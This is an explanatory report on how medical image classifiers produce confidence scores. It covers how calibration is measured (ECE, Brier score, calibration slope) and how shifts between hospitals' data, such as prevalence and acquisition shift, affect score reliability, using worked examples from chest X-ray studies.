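# Distribution shift in clinical imaging and the calibration of model confidence

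## How a medical image classifier produces a confidence score

A medical image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image such as an X-ray and outputs a probability for each finding its developers trained it to detect. The developers usually train it on images from one hospital or a few, and other hospitals then install it. Suppose a team at hospital A has trained a classifier to detect pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around the lung. Hospital B installs the classifier, which outputs 0.95 for one of its chest X-rays. A radiologist there would like this to mean that about 95 of every 100 images with that output show a pneumothorax. Whether it does depends on how the model computes the number and on whose images the developers used to train the model.

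The source cohort consists of the images, patients and labels that a team uses to train and first test a model. The target cohort consists of the images and patients that someone later applies the model to, whether at another hospital, on another scanner or just after some years have passed. The model's score is the probability of disease it assigns to an image, such as 0.95.

Researchers can simulate the move from A to B with public data. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) released 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) released 377,110 images of emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, a collection usually called MIMIC-CXR. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues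 (2026) trained two networks on the Stanford images and tested them for pneumothorax on 1,816 images from Boston. One network gave 26 of these images a score of 0.9 or more. According to their labels, 18 of the 26 (69%) showed a pneumothorax, while a reader who took the scores at face value would expect more than 90%. The sample is small (a standard 95% interval runs from about 50% to 84%), and a label or two may be wrong because software extracted them from written reports, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

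### From pixels to a probability

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, describe the whole computation for DenseNet-121, a common network design and the one used for those 26 scores. They trained their network on chest X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each image enters as 320 × 320 pixels, or 102,400 brightness values. Many layers of small filters turn these into a 10 × 10 grid with 1,024 numbers in every cell, each measuring how strongly some pattern appears in that part of the image. The network then averages each number across the 100 cells, which gives a single list of 1,024 numbers called the feature vector. All of the model's outputs for the image are computed from this vector alone.

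The last layer is the classifier head. For each finding it multiplies every number in the feature vector $h$ by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

$z = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_{1024}h_{1024} + b$

The sum $z$ is the logit, which can take any value from very negative to very positive. To turn it into a probability the model applies the sigmoid function:

$p = \sigma(z) = \dfrac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$

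A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of 3 gives 1/(1 + 0.050), or 0.95, so hospital B's image had a logit of about 3. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so a logit of 3 means odds of $e^3$, or about twenty to one, which correspond to a probability of 0.95. The curve flattens towards its ends, so raising the logit from 3 to 5 moves the score only from 0.95 to 0.993.

The sigmoid suits findings that can occur together, since a patient may have a pneumothorax and fluid around the lung at once and each finding has its own logit. Where the classes exclude one another, as with grades of a disease, developers use the softmax function, which divides one unit of probability among all $K$ classes:

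$p_k = \dfrac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+\dots+e^{z_K}}$

Softmax converts logits of 3, 1 and 0 for three classes into probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. With two classes, it gives the same result as a sigmoid applied to the difference between the logits. Both functions return a valid-looking probability for any input, even a hand X-ray given to a classifier trained on chest X-rays, because neither checks whether the image resembles the training images.

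*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses "confidence" in its usual technical sense, the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts. For a yes/no finding, this is the larger of the score and one minus the score. An image with a pneumothorax score of 0.03 is therefore classified as "no pneumothorax" with a confidence of 0.97, and a missed case can have as high a confidence as a false alarm.

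The score a radiologist sees may also be computed from several sigmoid outputs. Chapagai and colleagues averaged the scores of each X-ray and its mirror image. When a patient had more than one view of the chest, Irvin and colleagues took the highest score, so the result was never lower than the score from any single view.

### How training sets the score

Training begins with images whose labels are known: $y = 1$ if the finding is present and $y = 0$ if not. For each image a loss function, the cross-entropy, measures how bad the score was:

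$L = -[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$

A score of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05 if the pneumothorax is present and 3.0 if it is absent. An algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly, both in the head and in the layers before it, to lower the average loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Zhang and colleagues made ten passes through 191,027 images.

A classifier's score might be read as a probability because of the cross-entropy loss used in training. Suppose a group of training images all produce the same feature vector, and a share $q$ of them shows disease. The model must give them all the same score $p$, so their average loss is $-[q\log p+(1-q)\log(1-p)]$. Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives $p = q$. The loss is therefore lowest when the score equals the frequency of disease among those training images, and it does not account for the frequency among similar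 images at another hospital.

Many developers also alter the loss. Because diseased images are rare, Chapagai and colleagues gave each positive example extra weight, up to a cap of 8, which applied to pneumothorax. With that weight, the optimum becomes $p = 8q/(8q+1-q)$, so a score of 0.95 corresponds to a frequency of only about 0.70. A model trained this way may rank images very well, but its scores are too high even at the hospital that supplied the training data, unless someone corrects them afterwards. Training with cross-entropy encourages calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, but does not guarantee it.

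### Training, validation and test data

Developers commonly divide the source cohort into three parts. The training data determine the model's weights. Developers use the validation data to make choices such as when to stop training and where to put a threshold, and they don't use the test data until the end. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They split the data by patient rather than by image, as careful teams do, because two X-rays of the same person are so alike that training on one could help a model classify the other.

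The third part matters because making choices based on a set of images inflates the results on that set. Zhang and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on 202 validation images from Stanford, then reported its performance on those same images as the source result. Only seven of the images, about 3.5%, showed a pneumothorax. Any comparison with Boston that uses this result therefore has a baseline that is uncertain and probably somewhat too high.

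Even a clean random split of hospital A's images doesn't test the model on images from hospital B. The training and test images share the same scanners, technicians' habits, patient mix and labeling rule, so the test result estimates how the model will do on one more image from hospital A. A larger test set makes that estimate more precise, but it still doesn't measure performance at other hospitals. If the model relies on some local peculiarity, the test images have it too. Networks can easily pick up such peculiarities. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital system from the X-ray alone, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images.

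Tissue classifiers can be much less accurate at hospitals they were not trained on. Camelyon17 is a collection of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients at five hospitals. The benchmark suite *WILDS* (2020) cuts these slides into small patches, with the task of deciding whether a patch contains tumour, and takes its training and test patches from separate hospitals. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a DenseNet-121 trained on three of the hospitals correctly classified 96.6% of held-out patches from those three, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two, where guessing would give 50%. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) points out that the held-out patches from the training hospitals come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so some of the drop would probably have appeared on new slides from the same hospitals.

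### Thresholds and ranking

The software turns a score into a decision by flagging every image that scores above an operating threshold. Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy images that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. Castilla, D'Amorim and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, tested a commercial product at a university hospital in São Paulo and compared several rules for calling an X-ray abnormal. The most balanced rule had a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 86.1%. Rules with sensitivity above 92% had specificity below 69%, which means more than 310 false alarms per thousand healthy patients, compared with 139 under the most balanced rule.

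The threshold has no single correct value. Castilla and colleagues maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity (Youden's J statistic). Chapagai and colleagues maximised F1, a measure that balances sensitivity against the share of flags that are correct. Zech and colleagues reset the threshold on each test set to target 95% sensitivity, which a hospital can do only if it already has labels for its own images.

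The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it does not change when they all shift together. If every logit at hospital B were 2 lower than at hospital A, the AUC would be the same, but a score of 0.95 would become 0.73, and a diseased image that used to score 0.82 would score 0.38 and fall below a threshold of 0.5.

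Chapagai and colleagues tuned their DenseNet's thresholds on NIH data. Its sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lungs) was 42.4% on NIH images but 0.8% on CheXpert images, where it flagged one of the 121 X-rays with edema. Its AUC for edema on those same CheXpert images was 0.83. Across the eight findings that both collections label, the average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, so anyone who looked at that average alone would have concluded that the model worked well on the new data.

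AUC often falls too, though the evidence is mixed. A pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues trained at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. Performance was significantly worse outside the training hospitals in three of their five comparisons. The two exceptions both involved a collection from Indiana with just 39 pneumonia images, too few to rule out a sizeable drop. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pneumothorax AUC fell from 0.935 to 0.810 for the DenseNet and from 0.914 to 0.836 for the ResNet-50, but given those seven source cases, only the DenseNet's fall is clearly larger than the uncertainty. AUC can also fall within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report an AUC of 0.76 for detecting COVID-19 on one set of chest X-rays and 0.67 on a second, mostly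 later set from the same institution. In the São Paulo test, by contrast, the product reached an AUC of 0.955 for pneumothorax at a hospital absent from its training data. Its developers had drawn 275,399 training images from many sources, and the manufacturer paid for the study.

### How clinics use scores

The simplest use of a confidence score is to flag suspected findings. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at a Singapore hospital that does this and also reorders the worklist. Commercial software checks each chest X-ray for ten findings against preset thresholds and assigns one of four levels of urgency. An image with a suspected pneumothorax is rated "critical" and moves ahead of images that arrived earlier. When the radiologist opens the image, each suspected finding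 appears with a heat map and a probability, and the radiologist accepts or rejects it. Radiologists rejected at least one suggested finding in 46.7% of the 1,054 cases.

The average time from the start of a reading session to a finished report fell from 711 to 42 minutes for critical images. It fell almost as steeply for normal images, from 826 to 88 minutes, so the report-writing tool that came with the system probably explains much of the drop. The study cannot separate the tool's effect from that of the new reading order. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes similar triage for head CT and for scans of the lung arteries.

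These uses depend on different properties of the score. Sorting a worklist purely by score requires only that the scores rank cases correctly, which is what AUC measures. Flagging cases requires a threshold that suits the distribution of scores at the local site. A probability shown to the radiologist is useful only if it matches how often the finding is present among cases given that score, and a high AUC is no evidence that it does.

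A third use depends even more on the confidence score. The software acts on the images where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a human. Chapagai and colleagues tried a version of this at three sites, keeping only the half of the flags that were furthest above the threshold on the logit scale. The share of flags that were false fell at every site, by 6 to 14 percentage points. For the DenseNet on X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, it fell from 56.6% to 42.1%.

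## What calibration means and how it is measured

A radiologist who takes a score of 0.95 to mean that 95 of every 100 such images show a pneumothorax is assuming that the model is calibrated. A yes/no classifier is calibrated if, among the images with a score of $s$, a share $s$ shows the disease, and if this holds for every value of $s$. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, express the condition as

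$P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=s)=s$ for every $s$ from 0 to 1,

where $X$ is an image, $f(X)$ is its score, and $Y$ equals 1 if the disease is present.

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table from 1920 that compares 123 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. Fifteen forecasts put the chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and it rained after eight of them, or 53%. Nobody can check a single forecast this way, or a model's score for a single X-ray. A pneumothorax is either present or absent, so any score other than 0 or 1 will differ from the outcome, as Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*.

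Calibration is defined by the share of images that show disease, so it is a property of a model and a cohort together. Suppose that at hospital A half of the images with a score of 0.30 come from inpatients, of whom 50% have the disease, and half from outpatients, of whom 10% do. Overall 30% have it, so the score is calibrated. At an outpatient clinic only 10% of the images with that score would show disease, although neither the model nor the risk in either group has changed. To stay calibrated when the mix of patients changes, the score would have to be correct within each group. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe an even stricter condition, strong calibration, under which the predicted risk is correct for every combination of the model's inputs, but they consider it utopian.

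### Calibration and discrimination

AUC measures discrimination, the ability to rank diseased images above healthy ones. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the AUC unchanged but can ruin calibration. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but a woman who almost certainly had cancer would get an estimated risk below 1%.

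Less extreme errors also affect treatment. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes a British comparison of two models of cardiovascular risk, based on 2 million patients. The AUC was 0.776 for NICE Framingham and 0.771 for QRISK2-2011, so they ranked patients about equally well. But NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

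A model can also be perfectly calibrated and useless. Suppose that 6% of the X-rays at hospital B show a pneumothorax, and a program outputs 0.06 for every X-ray, regardless of the image. The program is perfectly calibrated because 0.06 is its only score and exactly 6% of the images with that score show a pneumothorax. However, its AUC is 0.5, so it cannot prioritize a worklist or identify which patients have the condition.

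### More than two classes

When a model chooses among several classes, such as grades of a cancer, it outputs a list of probabilities, and calibration can mean several things. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, look only at the class the model predicts. Among predictions with confidence $p$, a share $p$ should be correct:

$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p$

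This is top-label calibration, also known as confidence calibration. Full multiclass calibration requires that, among the images for which the model outputs the list $q_1, \dots, q_K$, a share $q_1$ belong to class 1, a share $q_2$ to class 2, and so on.

Top-label calibration can miss errors that matter when treatment depends on a class other than the most likely one. Suppose a model outputs 60% for grade I, 30% for grade II and 10% for grade III on each of 100 images. If 60 of them are grade I and the other 40 are all grade III, the model is top-label calibrated, since it predicts grade I with confidence 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. But 40% of these patients have the worst grade, to which the model gave a probability of 10%. Class-wise calibration, which checks the probability of each class separately, would reveal this error. Full calibration is stricter and hard to verify, because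 few images share the same list of probabilities. Gupta and Ramdas (2021) write in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* that checking it becomes infeasible with as few as four or five classes.

Gupta and Ramdas also object to the usual top-label definition because it pools patients with different predictions. In their example, a model predicts disease 1 for half the patients and disease 2 for the other half, always with confidence 0.6. The disease 1 predictions are right 20% of the time, and the disease 2 predictions are always right. The average accuracy is 60%, so the model counts as calibrated, even though 0.6 is far from the accuracy of either prediction. They therefore use "top-label calibration" for a stricter condition that must hold separately for each predicted class. Most other authors use the term in the looser sense, as this report does.

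### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

A network rarely gives two images the same score, so researchers sort the predictions into bins, often ten of equal width. A reliability diagram has one point per bin, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. As Guo and colleagues note, the diagram does not show how many images each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent 5 images or 5,000.

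In *Deep learning model calibration for improving performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification*, a study of chest X-rays and retinal photographs, Rajaraman, Ganesan and Antani (2022) interpret points below the diagonal as overconfidence. This is correct if the horizontal axis shows confidence. If it shows the score, this is correct only in the right half, where scores are above 0.5. A point at a score of 0.2 and a frequency of 0.1 is also below the diagonal, but the model is underconfident there, because it is 80% confident that the images are healthy and about 90% of them are.

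The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of images in each bin. Guo and colleagues define it as

$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\dfrac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of images in bin $m$, $n$ is the total, acc is the share of correct predictions and conf is the mean confidence. Suppose a model classifies 100 images. For 60 of them its mean confidence is 0.95 and its accuracy 0.90, and for the other 40 its mean confidence is 0.70 and its accuracy 0.60. Then

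$\text{ECE}=0.6\times|0.90-0.95|+0.4\times|0.60-0.70|=0.03+0.04=0.07$

Confidence and accuracy differ by 7 percentage points on average. The ECE does not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. If the accuracy in the bin of 40 were 0.80, the ECE would still be 0.07, but the model would be overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other.

The ECE has two versions for yes/no findings, and their values are not comparable. The original version compared the score with the share of positive cases, as *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) recounts. Researchers later compared confidence with accuracy instead, so that the measure would work for many classes. With two classes the confidence is never below 0.5, so half the bins stay empty, as *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out.

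The two versions of ECE can differ widely on the same predictions. Suppose 100 X-rays have a score of 0.8 and all of them show disease, while another 100 have a score of 0.2 and 40 of them show disease. Both scores are 0.2 too low, so the ECE on the score is 0.20. The confidence is 0.8 for all 200 images. The model is right about all 100 X-rays that it classifies as diseased and 60 of the 100 that it classifies as healthy, an accuracy of 0.8, so the ECE on the confidence is zero. Top-label calibration is therefore weaker even when there are only two classes, although Silva Filho and colleagues call the definitions of calibration equivalent in that case.

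If the bins are symmetrical around 0.5, the ECE on the confidence cannot exceed the ECE on the score, because it merges bins such as 0.1–0.2 and 0.8–0.9, whose errors may cancel. Readers therefore need to know which version each study used before comparing ECEs across studies. Some authors, including Zhang and colleagues, do not say which they used.

### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score requires no bins. For a yes/no finding it is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome:

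$\text{Brier}=\dfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$

The Brier score is the same whether it is computed from the model's score or its confidence. Zero is perfect, and a model that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25. Some studies add up the squared errors for both classes, which doubles these values.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and a little algebra separates them. Take all the images with score $s_k$, and let $o_k$ be the share of them that shows disease. Their average squared error is $o_k(1-s_k)^2+(1-o_k)s_k^2$, which simplifies to $(s_k-o_k)^2+o_k(1-o_k)$. Averaging over all scores, with $w_k$ the share of images that have score $s_k$ and $\bar{o}$ the overall disease rate, gives

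$\text{Brier}=\sum_k w_k(s_k-o_k)^2-\sum_k w_k(o_k-\bar{o})^2+\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$

The first sum is the calibration error, using squared rather than absolute differences. The second measures how well the scores separate groups with different disease rates, and it lowers the total. The last term depends only on the overall disease rate. For the 200 X-rays with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the overall rate is 0.7 and the formula gives 0.04 − 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.16. Replacing the scores with the true frequencies of 1.0 and 0.4 would remove the 0.04 and leave a Brier score of 0.12.

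A model that outputs the disease rate for everyone has no calibration error and no separation, so its Brier score is $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$. That is 0.25 if half the patients have the disease, 0.09 if a tenth do and about 0.01 if one in a hundred does. A low Brier score for a rare disease may therefore mean very little. The 2024 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes a scaled version that divides the score by this baseline. On the Boston X-rays, 5.9% of which showed a pneumothorax, Zhang and colleagues' DenseNet had an AUC of 0.810 but a Brier score of 0.057 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.065). Outputting 0.059 for every image would have given 0.056.

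Log loss is the cross-entropy from training, averaged over the test images. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats extreme errors. If a healthy image has a score of 0.99, the squared error is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. At 0.9999, the squared error barely changes because it cannot exceed 1. But the log loss doubles to 9.2, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate its average.

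Both measures are strictly proper, which means a model achieves the best expected value only by outputting the true probabilities. The ECE is not strictly proper, since the program that outputs 0.06 for every X-ray also has an ECE of zero.

### Calibration intercept and slope

Medical statisticians often describe miscalibration with two numbers. They take the logit $z$ of each score and fit a logistic regression of the outcome on it:

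$\log\dfrac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}=\alpha+\beta z$

A calibrated model has an intercept $\alpha$ of 0 and a slope $\beta$ of 1. If the slope is below 1, the scores are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low. If the slope is above 1, the scores are too close to the middle. A negative intercept indicates that scores are too high on average, and a positive intercept indicates that they are too low.

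The intercept depends on how the researchers fit it. Van Calster and colleagues (2024) hold the slope at 1 while fitting the intercept, so the intercept measures only the average error. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* estimates the slope and intercept together. The intercept is then the log odds of disease at a score of 0.5, and it can differ from zero even if the scores are right on average.

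In the 894 women, ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 and an intercept of 0.81. Its probabilities had about the right spread but were too low. An intercept of 0.81 multiplies the odds by $e^{0.81}$, or about 2.2, so a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to an actual risk of roughly 20%. The error matters because doctors often use 10% as the threshold for more extensive surgery. When researchers tested a coronary artery disease model from 18 European and American centres on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, they found an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. Its predicted risks were too high on average and too extreme.

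Unlike the ECE, the intercept and slope show the direction of an error, and estimating them takes less data than estimating a full calibration curve. But they describe only a straight line on the logit scale, so a model can have an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 while its scores are too high in one range and too low in another.

### How the ECE can mislead

Averaging within a bin can conceal errors. Suppose half the images in the top bin have a score of 0.91 and a disease frequency of 0.99, while the other half have a score of 0.99 and a frequency of 0.91. The bin's average score and overall disease frequency are both 0.95, so it adds nothing to the ECE, although every score is off by 0.08. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes this cancellation. Narrower bins reduce it but contain fewer images, so chance affects the observed frequencies more. The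 choice of bins alone can therefore change the ECE.

Errors also cancel between classes. Gupta and Ramdas tested a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For predictions with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, the mean confidence of 0.545 nearly matched the accuracy. But among these predictions, accuracy was about 20% for one predicted class and about 90% for another. Across several networks, an ECE that treats each predicted class separately was often two to three times the usual ECE.

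Small samples push the ECE up, as Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) explain in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*. By chance, the observed frequency in a bin will be above or below the true one. The ECE uses the absolute values of these deviations, so they add up instead of cancelling out. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the expected gap in a bin is about 0.8 times the standard error of the observed frequency. With a true disease rate of 10%, this is 2.4 percentage points for a bin of 100 images and about 5 for a bin of 25.

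The bias is largest for well-calibrated models. In one of their examples, a true error of 1.0 percentage point appears on average as 2.5, but a true error of 4.5 appears as 4.7. Two of the four corrections they propose estimate the bias as if the observed error were the true one, then subtract it. The other two estimate the true error that would produce the observed one on average. One of these, which shrinks the whole error curve by a single factor, removed the most bias in their simulations, though it can make the estimate slightly less accurate when the bias is already small.

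This bias can make a model look unfair to a minority. Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, trained networks to recognise malignant skin lesions in a Brazilian collection with about 20 times as many light-skinned as dark-skinned patients. The ECE was worse for dark-skinned patients, but the difference disappeared when the researchers cut the light-skinned group to the same size. Because smaller samples also make real differences harder to detect, they repeated the test on simulated data from a perfectly calibrated model, and the ECE again rose as the sample shrank. The calibration part of the Brier score was much less sensitive to sample size.

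A hospital that wants to check calibration locally needs many labelled images. In 2019, Van Calster and colleagues cited a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it for a calibration curve. If 6% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, finding 200 positive X-rays means labelling more than 3,300.

Rare diseases cause a different problem, which a larger sample does not solve. Each bin counts in proportion to its size, and most images are healthy and easy to recognise. Suppose a model outputs only two scores on 1,000 X-rays, 20 of which show a pneumothorax:

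| Score | Images | Diseased images expected from the score | Diseased images found | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 970 | 9.7 | 12 | 0.002 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 27 | 8 | 0.019 |

The ECE is 0.021 for both the score and the confidence. Most readers would call that good, even though only 27% of the 30 images flagged with a score of 0.90 show a pneumothorax, a gap of 0.63, and 12 of the 20 diseased patients have a score of 0.01. Adding another 9,000 healthy X-rays with scores near zero would lower the ECE to about 0.002 without making any of the 30 high scores more accurate. The DenseNet's 26 high-scoring images from Boston also have little effect on the ECE. They make up 1.4% of the test set, so even a gap of 30 percentage points would add only about 0.004.

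For this reason, some researchers also report the mean confidence on wrong predictions. In the example, with a threshold of 0.5, the model misses 12 cases with a confidence of 0.99 and raises 22 false alarms with a confidence of 0.90, so its mean confidence on errors is 0.93. Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast in Boston, where their ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.022 for pneumothorax but a mean confidence of 0.833 on its errors. For pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, the ECE was much higher at 0.181, but the mean confidence on errors was lower at 0.721.

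Confidence on errors does not measure calibration, however. If a calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions with a confidence of 0.95, about 50 will be wrong, and its confidence on those errors will be 0.95. The program that outputs 0.06 for every X-ray misses every pneumothorax with a confidence of 0.94. High confidence on errors means that a doctor could not use low confidence to spot them, but it does not show how many errors there are or whether there are more than the stated probabilities imply.

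## The five ways in which two hospitals' data can differ

The ECE or the calibration slope can show that a model's scores are wrong at a new hospital, but not why, and the right fix depends on the cause. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case. A model that predicts sepsis works well at one hospital and badly at another. Investigators notice that the input data differ, so they try a standard correction that gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new hospital's, but it barely helps. The two hospitals turn out to use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. This problem can be fixed by recalibrating the measurements, but not by reweighting patients.

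*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) sorts the possible differences into five types, using four variables. $X$ is the image, $Y$ is the label, and $Z$ is the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly and the image measures imperfectly. $D$ is the domain, 0 for the source cohort and 1 for the target cohort. Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distributions $P_{D=0}(X,Y)$ and $P_{D=1}(X,Y)$. The five types come from splitting the joint distribution into factors and noting which factor has changed.

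### Causal and anticausal tasks

How the distribution splits depends on whether the image causes the label or the disease causes the image. To tell which, Castro and colleagues propose asking whether the label could have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. If a dermatologist labels pictures of moles as benign, suspicious or malignant, painting an irregular edge onto a mole could change its label. The image therefore causes the label, and predicting the label is a causal task. If the label comes from a biopsy, editing the picture wouldn't change it, because the pathologist examines tissue. The cancer causes the mole's appearance, so predicting the biopsy result from the picture is an anticausal task, meaning that the model works backwards from effect to cause.

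In a causal task, the scanner turns the anatomy into an image and a reader turns the image into a label:

$P_D(X,Y,Z)=P_D(Z)\,P_D(X\mid Z)\,P_D(Y\mid X)$

In an anticausal task, the disease comes first. It alters the anatomy, and the scanner records the result:

$P_D(X,Y,Z)=P_D(Y)\,P_D(Z\mid Y)\,P_D(X\mid Z)$

Each factor describes a separate process, and Castro and colleagues assume that one can change while the others stay the same. If a hospital starts seeing more elderly patients, for example, its radiologists still label any given image as they did before. The two equations contain five different factors, since $P_D(X\mid Z)$ appears in both, and each factor corresponds to one type of shift.

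### The five types and their effect on calibration

The table lists the five types, with the closest term from general machine learning in brackets. The last column assumes a model that has learned the source cohort perfectly, so its score for every image $x$ is $P_{D=0}(Y=1\mid X=x)$, the frequency of positive labels among source images that look exactly like $x$. No real model achieves this, so "yes" describes the best case.

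| Type | What changes | Example | Does the perfect source model stay calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shift (covariate shift) | $P(Z)$, the mix of anatomies | Hospital B treats older patients | Yes, for the kinds of image that occur in the source cohort |
| Annotation shift (concept shift) | $P(Y\mid X)$, the label for a given image | Hospital B's radiologists label a faint shadow "pneumonia" less readily | No |
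| Prevalence shift (target shift) | $P(Y)$, the disease rate | Half the patients have the disease at A, a tenth at B | No |
| Manifestation shift (conditional shift) | $P(Z\mid Y)$, the anatomy that goes with the disease | Hospital B finds the disease at an earlier stage | No |
| Acquisition shift (domain shift) | $P(X\mid Z)$, the image of a given anatomy | Hospital B has a different scanner | In causal tasks as for population shift, in anticausal tasks no |

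A "no" means that calibration fails in general, although errors can cancel by luck.

Under population shift, $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same at both hospitals. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) notes that a model which had learned this relationship would be calibrated in both cohorts. Each target image with a score of $s$ would have a probability $s$ of a positive label, so a share $s$ of these images would have one. The source data must cover the target images, however. If hospital A has no X-rays of newborns, the model cannot learn from its data how often such X-rays have a positive label.

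A real model that is merely calibrated on average at hospital A has no such protection, as the score of 0.30 that was too high at the outpatient clinic illustrated. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove exactly when covariate shift leaves calibration unchanged. For every score $s$, the average true probability of disease among images with that score must be the same in both cohorts:

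$\mathbb{E}_{D=0}\bigl[P(Y=1\mid X)\mid f(X)=s\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{D=1}\bigl[P(Y=1\mid X)\mid f(X)=s\bigr]$

For the perfect model, both sides equal $s$. In the clinic example, the left side is 0.30 and the right side is 0.10. The condition can hold even if the images differ a great deal. Dong and colleagues give an example in which each image is replaced by a single number, which averages −0.5 in the source cohort and 0.5 in the target cohort. Both the true probability and the model's score depend only on the number's distance from zero, so the shift doesn't affect calibration. The model is badly calibrated, but no worse in the target cohort than in the source cohort, because a score of 0.75 corresponds to a true probability of 0.50 in both.

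Annotation shift changes $P(Y\mid X)$ by definition. For example, hospital A's radiologists might label 60% of images with a certain faint shadow as pneumonia, while hospital B's label 30%. A model that learned to score these images 0.60 from A's labels would then predict twice the frequency of pneumonia labels at B, even though the lungs and the X-rays are the same.

Prevalence shift leaves $P(X\mid Y)$ alone, so diseased patients look as they did before and so do healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease for a given image change by the same factor as the odds in the whole cohort. With a disease rate of $\pi_0$ at the source and $\pi_1$ at the target,

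$\text{odds}_{D=1}(x)=\text{odds}_{D=0}(x)\times\dfrac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$

If half the patients have the disease at hospital A and a tenth at hospital B, the odds of disease at B are 1/9 of those at A. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 at A but 1 to 1 at B, so only 50% of the images with that score show disease there. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) also argues that even the best possible source classifier needs a correction when class proportions change.

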